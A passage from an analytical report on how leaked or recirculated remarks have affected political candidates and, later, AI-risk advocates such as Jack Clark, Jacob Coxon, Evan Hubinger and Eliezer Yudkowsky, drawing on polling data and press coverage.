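Sides and another political scientist, Lynn Vavreck, had examined the video's effect in *The Gamble*, their book about the 2012 election. Obama led by about four points on the day the video was released. His lead was the same a week later and about a point smaller after two weeks. The video also didn't change how many people thought Romney cared about the wealthy, the middle class or "people like you".

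There was some movement among Republicans. In YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans who were undecided rose from 4% to nearly 12% in the two weeks after the video's release. After the first presidential debate, it fell to little more than 1%, and Romney's support among Republicans was eight points higher than just before the debate. Obama's deputy campaign manager, Stephanie Cutter, similarly said that about two percent of voters left Romney after the video but did not go to Obama and later returned to Romney.

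Nate Silver, who ran a polling model for *The New York Times*, reached a different conclusion about the same weeks. Mother Jones' *Nate Silver* (2012) reports his estimate that Obama's lead grew from 4.1 points on the day of release to 5.7 later that month. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a gain of 1.6 points is small enough that it could depend on the choice of polls and method, and Romney doesn't permanently lose many voters in either.

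People who were asked directly reported larger effects. In a Vanderbilt and YouGov survey, 24% of swing voters said the video made them less likely to vote for Romney, though Vanderbilt University's *Romney not hurt much in aftermath of '47 percent' clip* (2012) concluded that it had little effect on them. In a separate poll, 29% of independents said it made them less likely to vote for him, 15% said more likely and 53% said it made no difference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Romney's '47 percent' comments beginning to move the polls?*. These answers probably overstate the damage, because someone who was never going to vote for Romney can still say "less likely" to show disapproval.

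### Clinton's "deplorables" and her paid speech (2016)

Hillary Clinton made her best-known remark of the 2016 campaign to liberal donors in New York on 9 September. She said that "to just be grossly generalistic" half of Donald Trump's supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables". In a part of her remarks that most retellings leave out, she said the other half felt let down by the government and deserved understanding, as KPBS's *Hillary Clinton's 'Basket Of Deplorables,' In Full Context Of This Ugly Campaign* (2016) shows.

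Reporters were covering the fundraiser, so nobody had to leak the remarks. Michigan Public (2016) reproduces a transcript by Ruby Cramer of BuzzFeed. The story spread that night.

Trump attacked Hillary Clinton's "deplorables" remark in speeches and in a rapid-response advertisement. Bunk's *White Tribe Rising* describes how his side turned the insult into a label that mobilised his supporters within hours, instead of trying to show that she was wrong about them. The New Republic's *Hillary Clinton's "basket of deplorables" gaffe wasn't a gaffe* argued that voters seemed to agree with her.

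In FiveThirtyEight's polling average, Clinton led by 3.2 points the day before the fundraiser, 1.7 points a week later and 1.1 points on 20 September, before her lead widened again. But the lead had already been shrinking since mid-August. Two days after the fundraiser, she nearly collapsed at a memorial ceremony, and her campaign disclosed that she had pneumonia. The polls can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the remark.

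The other Clinton episode is closer to the problem of messages meant for one audience. In April 2013 she gave a paid speech to the National Multifamily Housing Council, a trade association for apartment owners. She told them that politicians need room to bargain, so "you need both a public and a private position". WikiLeaks published the passage on 7 October 2016, among emails that Russian intelligence officers had stolen from her campaign chairman. One of the emails showed that her staff had already flagged the passage as a risk.

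Clinton had refused to release transcripts of her paid speeches during the primaries, which may have made the leaked excerpts seem more revealing, since people tend to rate information more highly when they think it is secret. At a debate two days after the leak, she explained that she had been talking about Abraham Lincoln's methods for getting slavery abolished, and Trump mocked her for blaming Lincoln. Her opponents could now quote a sentence from the passage whenever they found a difference between any two of her statements, although the passage did not show that she had told two audiences incompatible things.

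Polls can't isolate how much the leak hurt Clinton, because *The Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women the same afternoon. Her lead grew over the next ten days. The Hoover Institution's *The 2016 Presidential Election* notes how many controversies there were that year, and the same problem affects almost any estimate of a single controversy's effect.

### Vance's "childless cat ladies" (2021 and 2024)

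In 2021, JD Vance, then a Senate candidate in Ohio, told Tucker Carlson's largely conservative Fox News viewers that the people running the country included "childless cat ladies who are miserable at their own lives". The interview was public from the start rather than leaked, and it recirculated in July 2024, after Trump chose Vance as his running mate. By then, his audience had grown from Ohio Republicans and Carlson's viewers to the whole national electorate.

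Vance said he had been sarcastic and had "nothing against cats", but The 19th (2024) quotes him insisting that the substance of his remark was true. The Democratic National Committee circulated polling on how unpopular the remark was in *JD Vance's Dangerous and Weird Attacks on Women Are Wildly Unpopular*. In September, Taylor Swift called herself a childless cat lady when she endorsed Kamala Harris (Ipsos, *Why America's childless cat ladies are more than just Taylor Swift*, 2024). Some of the people he had insulted thus took up the label themselves, as Trump's supporters had with "deplorables".

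Vance's ratings fell. AP-NORC Center (2024) found that 22% of adults viewed him unfavourably in a poll that closed on 15 July, the day Trump picked him as his running mate. Blueprint, a Democratic pollster, measured his net favourability at -7 on 21–22 July and -11 on 4 August, according to Semafor's *Poll* (2024). Change Research later found that 42% viewed him unfavourably, up 15 points since June.

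Some of that decline would have happened anyway. *Trump Standing by Vance After Challenging Start* (Von Drehle, 2024) reports that Vance was already at -6 just after the Republican convention, before most people had heard the clip. *Voters Disagree With Many of J.D. Vance's Controversial Statements* (Data for Progress, 2024) found that 30% of voters still didn't know enough about him to have an opinion. Democrats were also attacking his views on abortion and divorce at the time.

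The Daily Beast reports that in Blueprint's August survey, half of respondents had heard the "cat ladies" remark and 55% said it bothered them, so some must have first learned of it from the pollster's question. Trump and Vance won in November, and these surveys can't show whether the remark lost them any votes.

### Jay Jones's texts (2022 and 2025)

On 8 August 2022, Jay Jones, a Democrat and former member of Virginia's House of Delegates, texted Carrie Coyner, a Republican and former colleague there. He wrote that if he had two bullets and had to choose between Hitler, Pol Pot and Todd Gilbert, the Republican speaker of the House, Gilbert would get both. Coyner asked him to stop. Gilbert's children also came up in the exchange, and Jones wrote that people changed their minds on policy only when they felt pain personally.

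*National Review* published the texts on 3 October 2025, more than three years later and a month before the election in which Jones was the Democratic candidate for attorney general. It did not name its source. PJ Media's *Dirty Trick Alert* (2026) infers from details in the article that Coyner supplied the texts and that Republicans had waited for the best moment to release them. PJ Media is a partisan conservative site with no apparent reason to invent a Republican plot, but it presents this account as a suspicion.

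The Associated Press and Politico confirmed that the texts were real, and Jones apologised. His opponent, the Republican incumbent Jason Miyares, spent $1.5 million on advertisements about them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jones narrowly defeats Miyares in Virginia attorney general race despite violent text* (2025). One included the question, "Can you trust Jay Jones to protect your children?" Winsome Earle-Sears, the Republican candidate for governor, tried to link every Democrat on the ballot to the texts and called Jones "the poster child for the Democratic establishment", according to Potomac Local's *'Let in the Light'* (2025). Her opponent, Abigail Spanberger, condemned the texts but did not ask Jones to withdraw. She also took his name off her campaign bus, as well as that of Ghazala Hashmi, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, according to NOTUS (2025).

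The polls moved more clearly here than in any of the earlier cases. Washington Post-Schar School polls had Jones ahead by 51% to 45% in late September and tied at 46% in mid-October. *Schar–Washington Post Poll Shows Tight Virginia Attorney General Race* (Chamala, 2025) reports that 51% of registered voters in the later poll thought he should withdraw. George Mason University's *Washington Post-Schar School Poll Tallies Impact of Text Scandal in Statewide Races* (2025) notes that more voters had moved to "neither".

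Jones won by 6.7 points, although the final polling averages had him about a point and a half behind. *Dissecting 2025 Election Results With J. Miles Coleman And Kyle Kondik* (Schar School of Policy and Government, 2025) notes that he did better than Harris had in Virginia a year earlier, though he was the weakest Democrat on the statewide ticket. In an exit poll that Townhall reports second-hand, 45% of voters called the texts disqualifying, close to Miyares's 46% share of the vote.

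Jones won, but the texts appear to have reduced his margin. Hashmi ran on the same day, in the same state and for the same party, so her result gives some idea of how he might have done without them. In the September poll, Jones led by six points and Hashmi by four. In the election, she won by 11.6 points and his margin was about five points smaller. Relative to hers, his margin therefore fell by about seven points, which is three or four points of vote share.

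That figure is rough because it rests on one September poll with a margin of error of more than three points for each candidate. Jones might also have lost ground without the texts, since Miyares was an incumbent with about $23 million. News of an old reckless driving case against Jones had also broken the day before the texts (McKinnon, 2025, *'Negative Partisanship' Seen as Keeping Democrat Jones Afloat in Virginia AG Race*). Still, the figure is probably the best estimate available for any of these episodes, because it allows for the national mood. Scripps News (2025) credits Jones's victory to voters' dissatisfaction with the White House, which would have helped Hashmi as well.

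### Attention, opinion and votes

| Remark | News coverage | Opinion of the speaker | Votes or voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, "bitter" | Heavy | No clear measure | Flat nationally, disputed in Pennsylvania |
| Brown, "bigoted woman" | Very heavy | Disputed | No clear change |
| Romney, "47 percent" | Very heavy | No change in whether he seemed to care | Small and probably temporary loss |
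| Clinton, "deplorables" | Very heavy | No clear measure | Small fall that had begun earlier |
| Clinton, paid speech | Moderate, behind the Trump tape | No clear measure | Cannot be isolated |
| Vance, "cat ladies" | Heavy | Fell, partly for other reasons | Cannot be isolated |
| Jones, texts | Heavy in Virginia | Half of voters wanted him out | About seven points of margin, but he won |

Coverage is a poor guide to the other two columns, partly because editors and readers like stories about leaked remarks for their own sake. Ryan (2015) ran a field experiment on which campaign messages partisans choose to look at, and connected the results to the media's habit of covering candidates' blunders instead of their policy differences.

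Voters can also think less of a candidate without changing their vote. Many Virginians who disapproved of the texts must still have preferred a Democratic attorney general. Party loyalty also gave Romney's wavering supporters a reason to come back, and it probably helped both men more than anything they said in their own defence.

### Why one case rarely identifies an effect

Measuring a leak's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. Analysts usually use a poll from the week before instead, which assumes that nothing else changed. But other news often broke around the same time, such as Clinton's pneumonia, the Trump recording and Jones's driving record.

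A leak can also hurt a candidate without moving the polls. Sides and Vavreck argue that presidential polls are stable largely because the two campaigns are about equally effective and cancel each other out. So a leak might lower a candidate's support by two points while good advertising wins them back. Without the leak, the same advertising would have left the candidate two points higher.

Polls also change when different people answer them. Gelman and colleagues attribute much of the apparent movement in the 2012 campaign to this. If Romney's supporters were embarrassed by the video and stopped answering pollsters for two weeks, his support would seem to dip and then recover, even if nobody had changed their mind. The same effect could have made Jones look weaker in October than he was, but the polls also underestimated Spanberger, so his texts can't explain all of the error.

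Interviewing the same people twice removes much of this problem. YouGov did so in 2012 after Obama said the private sector was "doing fine", a remark Republicans used against him. People who could identify the remark changed their opinion of him no more than people who couldn't. However, people who follow politics closely enough to notice a gaffe tend to have settled views already, and the remark was mild compared with Jones's.

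The hardest problem in estimating the effect of leaked remarks is that only some become known. A donor may hear something offensive at a dinner and tell nobody, or a reporter may find a recording too dull to publish. The famous cases are the ones editors expected to matter, so their effects should be larger than those of a typical leak. If even these mostly moved polls by a couple of points, an ordinary leaked remark probably does very little to a national campaign. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because a candidate who drops out early after a leak, or never runs, leaves no polling series to study.

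### What the damaging remarks share

The most obvious feature these remarks share is contempt for people who were not present. Obama, Romney, Clinton and Vance each described one group of voters to another, and critics heard Brown's words the same way. KPBS advised candidates to stop generalising about their opponents' supporters. An insult to a group can be short enough to print on a sticker, and it gives every member a personal reason to care about it.

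Contempt for a group seems to explain how long people keep quoting a remark better than how many votes it loses. Obama's remark was a clear example of such contempt, but his national support didn't change. Jones's texts, which did the most measurable harm, were about one politician and his family rather than a group.

Many commentators attribute the damage to suspicions voters already had about the candidate. Beckett (2010), in *Brown and the bigoted woman*, thought Brown's words were important because they revealed his "real character" just as swing voters were judging it. On this view, "47 percent" hurt Romney because people already saw him as a rich man who looked down on others. The Republican consultant Matt Mackowiak argues nearly the reverse in The Christian Science Monitor's *John Kasich and women who 'left the kitchen'*. He thinks a remark that fits a candidate's brand probably does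 little damage, and that the harmful remarks are those that contradict it.

The polling slightly favours Mackowiak's view. Romney's remark closely fitted his image, and opinions about whether he cared did not change, perhaps because people who already thought him uncaring learned little from it. Vance and Jones were less well known, so the clip and the texts could shape people's first impressions of them. Commentators may expect remarks that confirm a suspicion to be so damaging because such remarks are easy to believe and report.

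All of these episodes also left a record of the exact words. Without one, the speaker can deny a remark or dispute the wording, and reporters have to rely on a guest's memory. Text messages can serve as the record, as in Jones's case, where he acknowledged them and two news organisations had authenticated them. Brown's case shows that a recording isn't enough to do serious electoral harm. Viewers heard the remark and saw him listen to the recording, but Labour's support held. A remark may almost need a record to become a national story, but that is partly the selection problem again, because editors drop most stories they can't confirm.

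The speaker's position may matter more than any of these features. Jones was running for a lesser office, and his voters could reject him and still support the rest of the ticket. Sides also says that gaffes can do more harm in primaries, where party labels don't keep voters from switching candidates. That fits the uncertain result in Pennsylvania better than it fits the flat national polls.

### What carries over to issue advocacy

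An advocate for or against an AI bill is in some ways less vulnerable to leaked remarks than a candidate. There is no election day, so an opponent with a recording has no single best time to release it, and the cause has time to recover. But a hearing or floor vote can give the opponent such a time. For example, an AI company's remark to investors about replacing clerical workers would be most useful to its critics in the week legislators voted on a jobs measure.

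Party loyalty protects advocates less than it protects candidates. Most people have no long-standing attachment to a position on AI regulation, so someone who wavers after a leak has less reason to come back. Issue campaigns may resemble primaries more than general elections in this respect, so the Romney result is less reassuring for an advocate than for a presidential candidate.

Advocacy also depends on fewer people than an election does. Jones could survive half the electorate wanting him to withdraw, but a campaign group may need the support of three undecided committee members. Leaked contempt seems to lose a candidate few votes in a large electorate, but a leaked memo mocking one of those members could decide the outcome, and no opinion poll would detect the damage.

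A movement often has no single candidate, so it can distance itself from whoever made the remark. The Virginia governor's race is an encouraging example. *Do political scandals still matter?* found that the margin had shifted by only half a point since 1 October, in the Democrats' favour, despite Earle-Sears's efforts to blame the whole ticket. But voters could see Spanberger and Jones as separate people, with separate lines on the ballot. Few people can tell AI safety organisations or industry coalitions apart, so an opponent may find it easier to present one person's words as what all of them privately think.

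## How podcasts, speeches and posts reach hostile audiences

Podcasts, conference talks and social media posts are often addressed to a particular audience but open to everyone, so opponents can usually get the exact words without a leak. Opponents still have to notice the material and find a short passage that works against the speaker.

### Jack Clark's speech at The Curve

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke at The Curve, a Berkeley conference attended by many people who work on AI. On 13 October he published the speech in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, he compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

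Clark assumed his listeners already knew a lot about AI. He told them that the technology would go further than anyone expected, "other than perhaps the people in this audience". He mentioned a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid jump in AI's abilities) and reward functions without explaining either. He also said that Anthropic's newest model showed more "situational awareness", meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Specialists use that term without implying that a model is conscious, but an outsider could easily take it to mean that, especially as Clark went on to say of the pile of clothes, "I am sure it is coming to life".

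Even in Berkeley, someone asked whether Clark's argument depended on AI systems being sentient. Clark added a preamble to the published version that mentioned the question and explained that it did not.

Clark wanted a wider audience for the speech, in which he urged his listeners to "tell far more people beyond these venues what we're worried about". Publishing it was therefore a context collusion, meaning that he merged the audiences on purpose, although he presumably did not choose the reader who made it famous.

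That reader was the White House adviser David Sacks, who shared the essay on X the same week. The blogger thezvi quotes his comment in *AI #138 Part 2*. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that favour one company over its competitors.

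Sacks made an accusation about Clark's motives and did not quote the essay. Clark therefore could not answer him by pointing to the full text, as he could have answered a misleading quotation.

Press reports quoted the essay. PYMNTS's *Tensions Flare Between White House and Anthropic Over AI Regulation* (2025) quotes Clark as saying that companies are growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", and then that larger systems seem to "display awareness that they are things". An ellipsis between the two quotes replaces two dry sentences, in which Clark said that developers test each larger system and find it better at economically useful work. The article also leaves out the preamble about sentience. It keeps his proposal to ask the public how they feel and to listen, so its readers would get a fair idea of what he wanted, but his reasons would seem more mystical than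 they did in the essay.

Clark's requests were mild. He thought people should press AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". An opponent trying to show that Anthropic hoped to gain from public fear could have used that sentence much more effectively than the creature. It is some evidence that Clark expected public alarm to make stronger rules possible, but not that he was faking his own alarm or wanted to shut out competitors.

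Several people replied to Sacks that Clark was obviously sincere, including Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with no commercial reason to defend Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so "batshit to normies" without believing it, which would make the passages that were easiest to mock the best evidence of good faith. thezvi, who collected these replies, sides firmly with Clark, so the selection may be slanted. But the technology journalist Albergotti (2025) also concluded, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it".

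Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, made a more substantial criticism. He wrote that AI safety organisations employ people with too narrow a range of views, and asked how many of their staff put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of this. Clark answered Sacks politely and didn't repeat the language about creatures that had drawn Sacks's attention. He responded to Sacks's worry about startups by writing that Anthropic wanted a federal standard with a threshold that would exempt them, and offered to work with Sacks on it.

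The dispute continued for weeks. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and that Amodei publicly rebutted Sacks and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. The following month, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex".

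It is hard to say how much harm the essay did. None of these accounts gives a view count for either post, and Anthropic and the White House were already at odds. PYMNTS notes that the company had opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and that Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Sacks might have made a similar attack without the essay.

### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon said that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly everything. He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely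 think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That sentence spread furthest, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes it in full.

At the end of the thread, Coxon asked researchers at the AI labs whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run" (a round of training by trial and error) without understanding the system's mind. Few people outside the labs would know what that meant, but the thread's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million a day later, according to Fortune (2026).

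Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI systems that improve themselves until they become superintelligent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* cites a BBC figure of more than 10 million views for his first post but gives no figure for the follow-up. Because he put the qualification in a separate post, people could share the entire first post without it.

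Many people did. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes the first post in full and does not mention the second. He wrote the day after Coxon resigned and may not have seen the second post. But he also writes that Anthropic's staff "declared that they have no interest in stopping". None of the posts says this, and Coxon had just quit. Newport may have been thinking of Coxon's remark that people at Anthropic feel locked in a race, but that remark describes a company that believes it can't stop alone.

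PJ Media, a conservative site, called Coxon's thread the "we're all going to die" tweet and said he runs an anti-AI NGO. It gave no source for this, and other accounts of his career don't mention an NGO. It also quoted Sacks saying on the *All-In* podcast that Coxon was "clearly working with these doomer groups". Sacks's claim has slightly more support, because Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs an AI safety advocacy organisation, said he had counselled Coxon before the resignation.

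Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* made fun of Hubinger's estimate by comparing it to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. It also left out his follow-up.

Writers with no obvious hostility also left out qualifications. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports Hubinger's figure without making clear that it was a personal estimate. The OECD monitoring site's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), omits what he said about current models. Another article from Fortune (2026) instead weakened Coxon's claim by attributing the fear to "some" people who work on AI.

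| What they wrote | How others retold it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI's builders believe it "could kill us all" | PJ Media: "we're all going to die" | A possibility that others believe in became his own prediction |
| The same sentence | Fortune: "some" think AI could threaten human life | The claim covers fewer people |
| Hubinger: "I personally think it is >10%" | CBS News: there was "more than a 10% chance" | The word "personally" is gone |
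| Hubinger: risk from present models is low | Newport, Tom's Hardware and OECD leave it out | Readers may think he meant today's chatbots |
| Hubinger: Anthropic "is trying its best" | Newport quotes this, then adds "no interest in stopping" | The addition contradicts the quotation |

Leaving out the remark about present models matters most, because it changes what readers are told to fear. Dropping "personally" also matters. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Hubinger's figure was neither a company forecast nor a measurement, and that some researchers put it close to zero. Hubinger himself made it harder to see that the figure was his own by writing "we" in one sentence and "I" in the next.

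Coxon also said in his thread that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He could mean that they change only the emphasis, by using calmer words with reporters, or that they change the claim, by telling reporters that the danger is remote and telling colleagues that it could kill everyone within a few years. Coxon named nobody and gave no examples, so his readers can't tell which he meant.

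Others suspected a sales pitch, as Sacks had with Clark. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market listings. Coxon told Axios that he had left the company two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer for Coxon, but Hubinger still worked there. The Associated Press also reported that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

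The wording alone can't explain how widely Coxon's thread spread. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days, less than 1% of the views Coxon's thread had by the day after he posted it.

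Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more willing to listen after turning against data centres early in 2026. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Both explanations fit, and one case isn't enough to tell them apart. Either way, someone about to post a warning can't predict how far it will spread from how far similar warnings spread a few months earlier.

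### Old lines that opponents brought back

A post on X tends to reach hostile readers within days, but a remark can take years to reach them. In June 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, gave an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reports him as saying that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The longer wording in TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* includes a "sort of". Altman also said that if he were President Obama he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research.

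People worried about AI risk were the first to recirculate the line. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), which presented the line approvingly alongside the $100 billion.

Critics began quoting Altman's line much later. In June 2023, Shin (2023) opened a list of his quotations with it in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, and noted that he had been at least partly joking. By the time Tom's Guide published *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, people were sharing the line without its second half as proof that even AI's builders expect catastrophe. Capital Brief used both halves to argue that AI leaders should not be baffled when the public believes them. None of these accounts includes the number of people who have seen the line.

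Tom's Guide argues that the missing half shows Altman wasn't making a forecast. This seems generous, because "probably" is a forecast and he doesn't withdraw it in the second half. The second half does make the remark sound more like a joke, but an unsympathetic listener could find the full version worse, since he appears to be weighing the end of the world against good investments. The $100 billion remark would help him more, because it shows he took the danger seriously, but Tom's Guide doesn't mention it.

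Another line began in print and later recirculated on podcasts. In March 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". According to Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the investor Marc Andreessen and others described this as a call for violence almost immediately. Opponents did so again in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. There is no figure for how many people saw the line either time.

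Liron Shapira spent an episode of *Doom Debates*, his podcast about AI risk, debating the line with John Alioto, an AI engineer who thinks it is violent rhetoric. Shapira argued that Yudkowsky was only describing how states would enforce a treaty as a last resort, as they would any international law. Alioto objected that the proposal made no exception for countries that had never signed.

The original text supports each of them on one point. In the passage, Yudkowsky was writing about governments and did not ask individuals to attack anybody, so people who use the line to explain a firebombing are misusing it. But he was explicitly discussing "a country outside the agreement", and he told readers to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. Shapira's paraphrase, about someone who violates a treaty, is milder. Quoting the whole paragraph corrects the worst reading of the line but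 doesn't answer Alioto's objection.

Opponents used even shorter excerpts after the attack. NonZero Newsletter reports that Krishnan pointed to the title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares chose that title to stand alone on a cover, so they can hardly object that it was taken out of context.

Hostile audiences may also blame a group with an open forum for messages its staff didn't write. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports a statement by the campaign group PauseAI that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". Shapira says that people treated his membership as a smoking gun.

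AI risk messages have hostile audiences on the left as well. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by critics of the AI industry, speakers discussed an AI risk event featuring Senator Bernie Sanders. They complained that he focused on "doomerism" and mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. An advocate who drops those subjects to keep a safety-minded audience's attention may annoy people who would otherwise support regulation.

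### What makes a recording easy to excerpt

A long recording gives an opponent more sentences to choose from, and podcasters now make the useful ones much easier to find. Shapira published a transcript of his debate with Alioto, with time stamps and headings such as "Does High P(Doom) Imply Violence?" (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe). An opponent could search the text for "airstrike" and find that moment in the video within a minute. The episode also opens with a heated exchange, placed before the introductions, which can be used as a clip without paying anyone to make one.

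Hypotheticals are risky because the condition and the answer are easy to separate. In his notes for the episode, Shapira asks whether his side is calling for violence as a last resort if someone egregiously violates an established policy. He answers "Yes", then says that this is standard for any governance proposal. A clip that kept only the words "calling for violence" and "Yes" would be a very damaging contextomy. He would have been safer starting with the comparison to other laws.

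Before using the Unabomber as an example of how violence discredits a cause, Alioto said it would be hard to explain "without somebody gonna clip this".

Stated probabilities fit easily in a headline, and people soon repeat them without their conditions. Shapira told Alioto that his estimate was around 50%, and that he often says 10% to 90% because he isn't trying to be precise. Seconds later, Alioto was calling it "a coin flip on the end of the world". If the range can disappear in a courteous conversation, a stranger with a screenshot is unlikely to preserve it. But a speaker who never gives a number leaves listeners to guess what "serious risk" means, and critics may call that evasive. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the number, as in "more than 10% within a decade, from future systems and not today's", would have helped Hubinger.

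Jokes and metaphors depend on a shared mood that a transcript doesn't record. Altman's interviewer could hear the tone of his remark, but Shin had to describe that tone to readers eight years later. Clark meant his creature metaphor seriously, but it also depended on listeners knowing which parts were literal.

A partisan host interprets a message for listeners before anyone has clipped the recording. Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, so his listeners heard about Coxon from someone who already believed in a doomer conspiracy, and PJ Media could then quote him as its authority. Such shows also attract the other side's attention. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei rarely posts on X but wrote a long defence there in August 2026 after the investor Gavin Baker discussed him on the podcast. A partisan host's opponents will probably hear a guest's interview too, though it isn't clear from these examples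 how much the host's politics add to exposure.

Long formats give opponents more material, but they also let a speaker explain. A few days after his thread, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* printed the explanation next to his original words. Clark's full essay was online when Sacks attacked it, and thezvi told his readers to stop and read the whole thing. Full context does not reliably undo a bad first impression, as McGlone's experiments with shortened quotations suggest, but a speaker's defenders can cite it.

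Messages that recirculate can also win supporters. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He also lists Sanders's plan for legislation, but CBS News dates Sanders's statement on a ban to 3 September, five days before Coxon posted, so the thread can't have persuaded him. Cruz may also have been worried before the thread.

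The Associated Press reports that President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. Newport called the rhetoric of Anthropic's staff "deranged" and does not believe that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent. But he wanted the companies to stop building their riskiest systems and suggested that Congress should act. His article was bad publicity for Anthropic, but in it he asked for something close to what Coxon wanted.

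## Private briefings, fundraisers, memos and group chats

Clark and Coxon published their own words, so their critics only had to find them. When words come from a closed setting, someone who was there or has a copy must pass them on before critics can use them. Romney's dinner for donors is the usual example, but several of the AI cases from 2026 differed from it. In some, the speaker's own side supplied the words, and in one, nobody has shown that the man quoted said them.

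### How words leave a closed setting

The simplest way for a private meeting to become public is for an attendee to talk about it. In May 2026, OpenAI staff questioned Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, about its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, citing one employee, describes the meeting as tense. It reports what the staff wanted but not what Lehane told them.

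| Route | What outsiders receive | How the speaker can reply |
|---|---|---|
| An attendee talks | A summary or a remembered phrase | She can deny it, and outsiders must decide whom to believe |
| Someone records | The exact words and the tone | She can object to the recording or publish a fuller one |
| Someone forwards a document | The exact words, often all of them | She can explain them or say that they are out of date |
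| A court or legislature compels disclosure | Exact words, perhaps years old, that one side in a dispute has picked out | She can produce the rest of the correspondence, if she kept it |
| The speaker's own side releases it | Whatever that side chose to include | She rarely needs to, though critics may ask what is missing |

Advocates probably think least about compelled disclosure. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of emails between the company's founders into public court files, along with passages from Brockman's private diary. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him in the same case for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. A subpoena can put messages in front of the other side's lawyers,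 who are already a hostile audience, even though it does not by itself make them public.

Public-records laws can also expose private briefings. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts Congress but covers federal agencies, so anyone who requests a briefing paper that an advocate emailed to an agency may be able to get it.

### What the Chatham House Rule and "off the record" prevent

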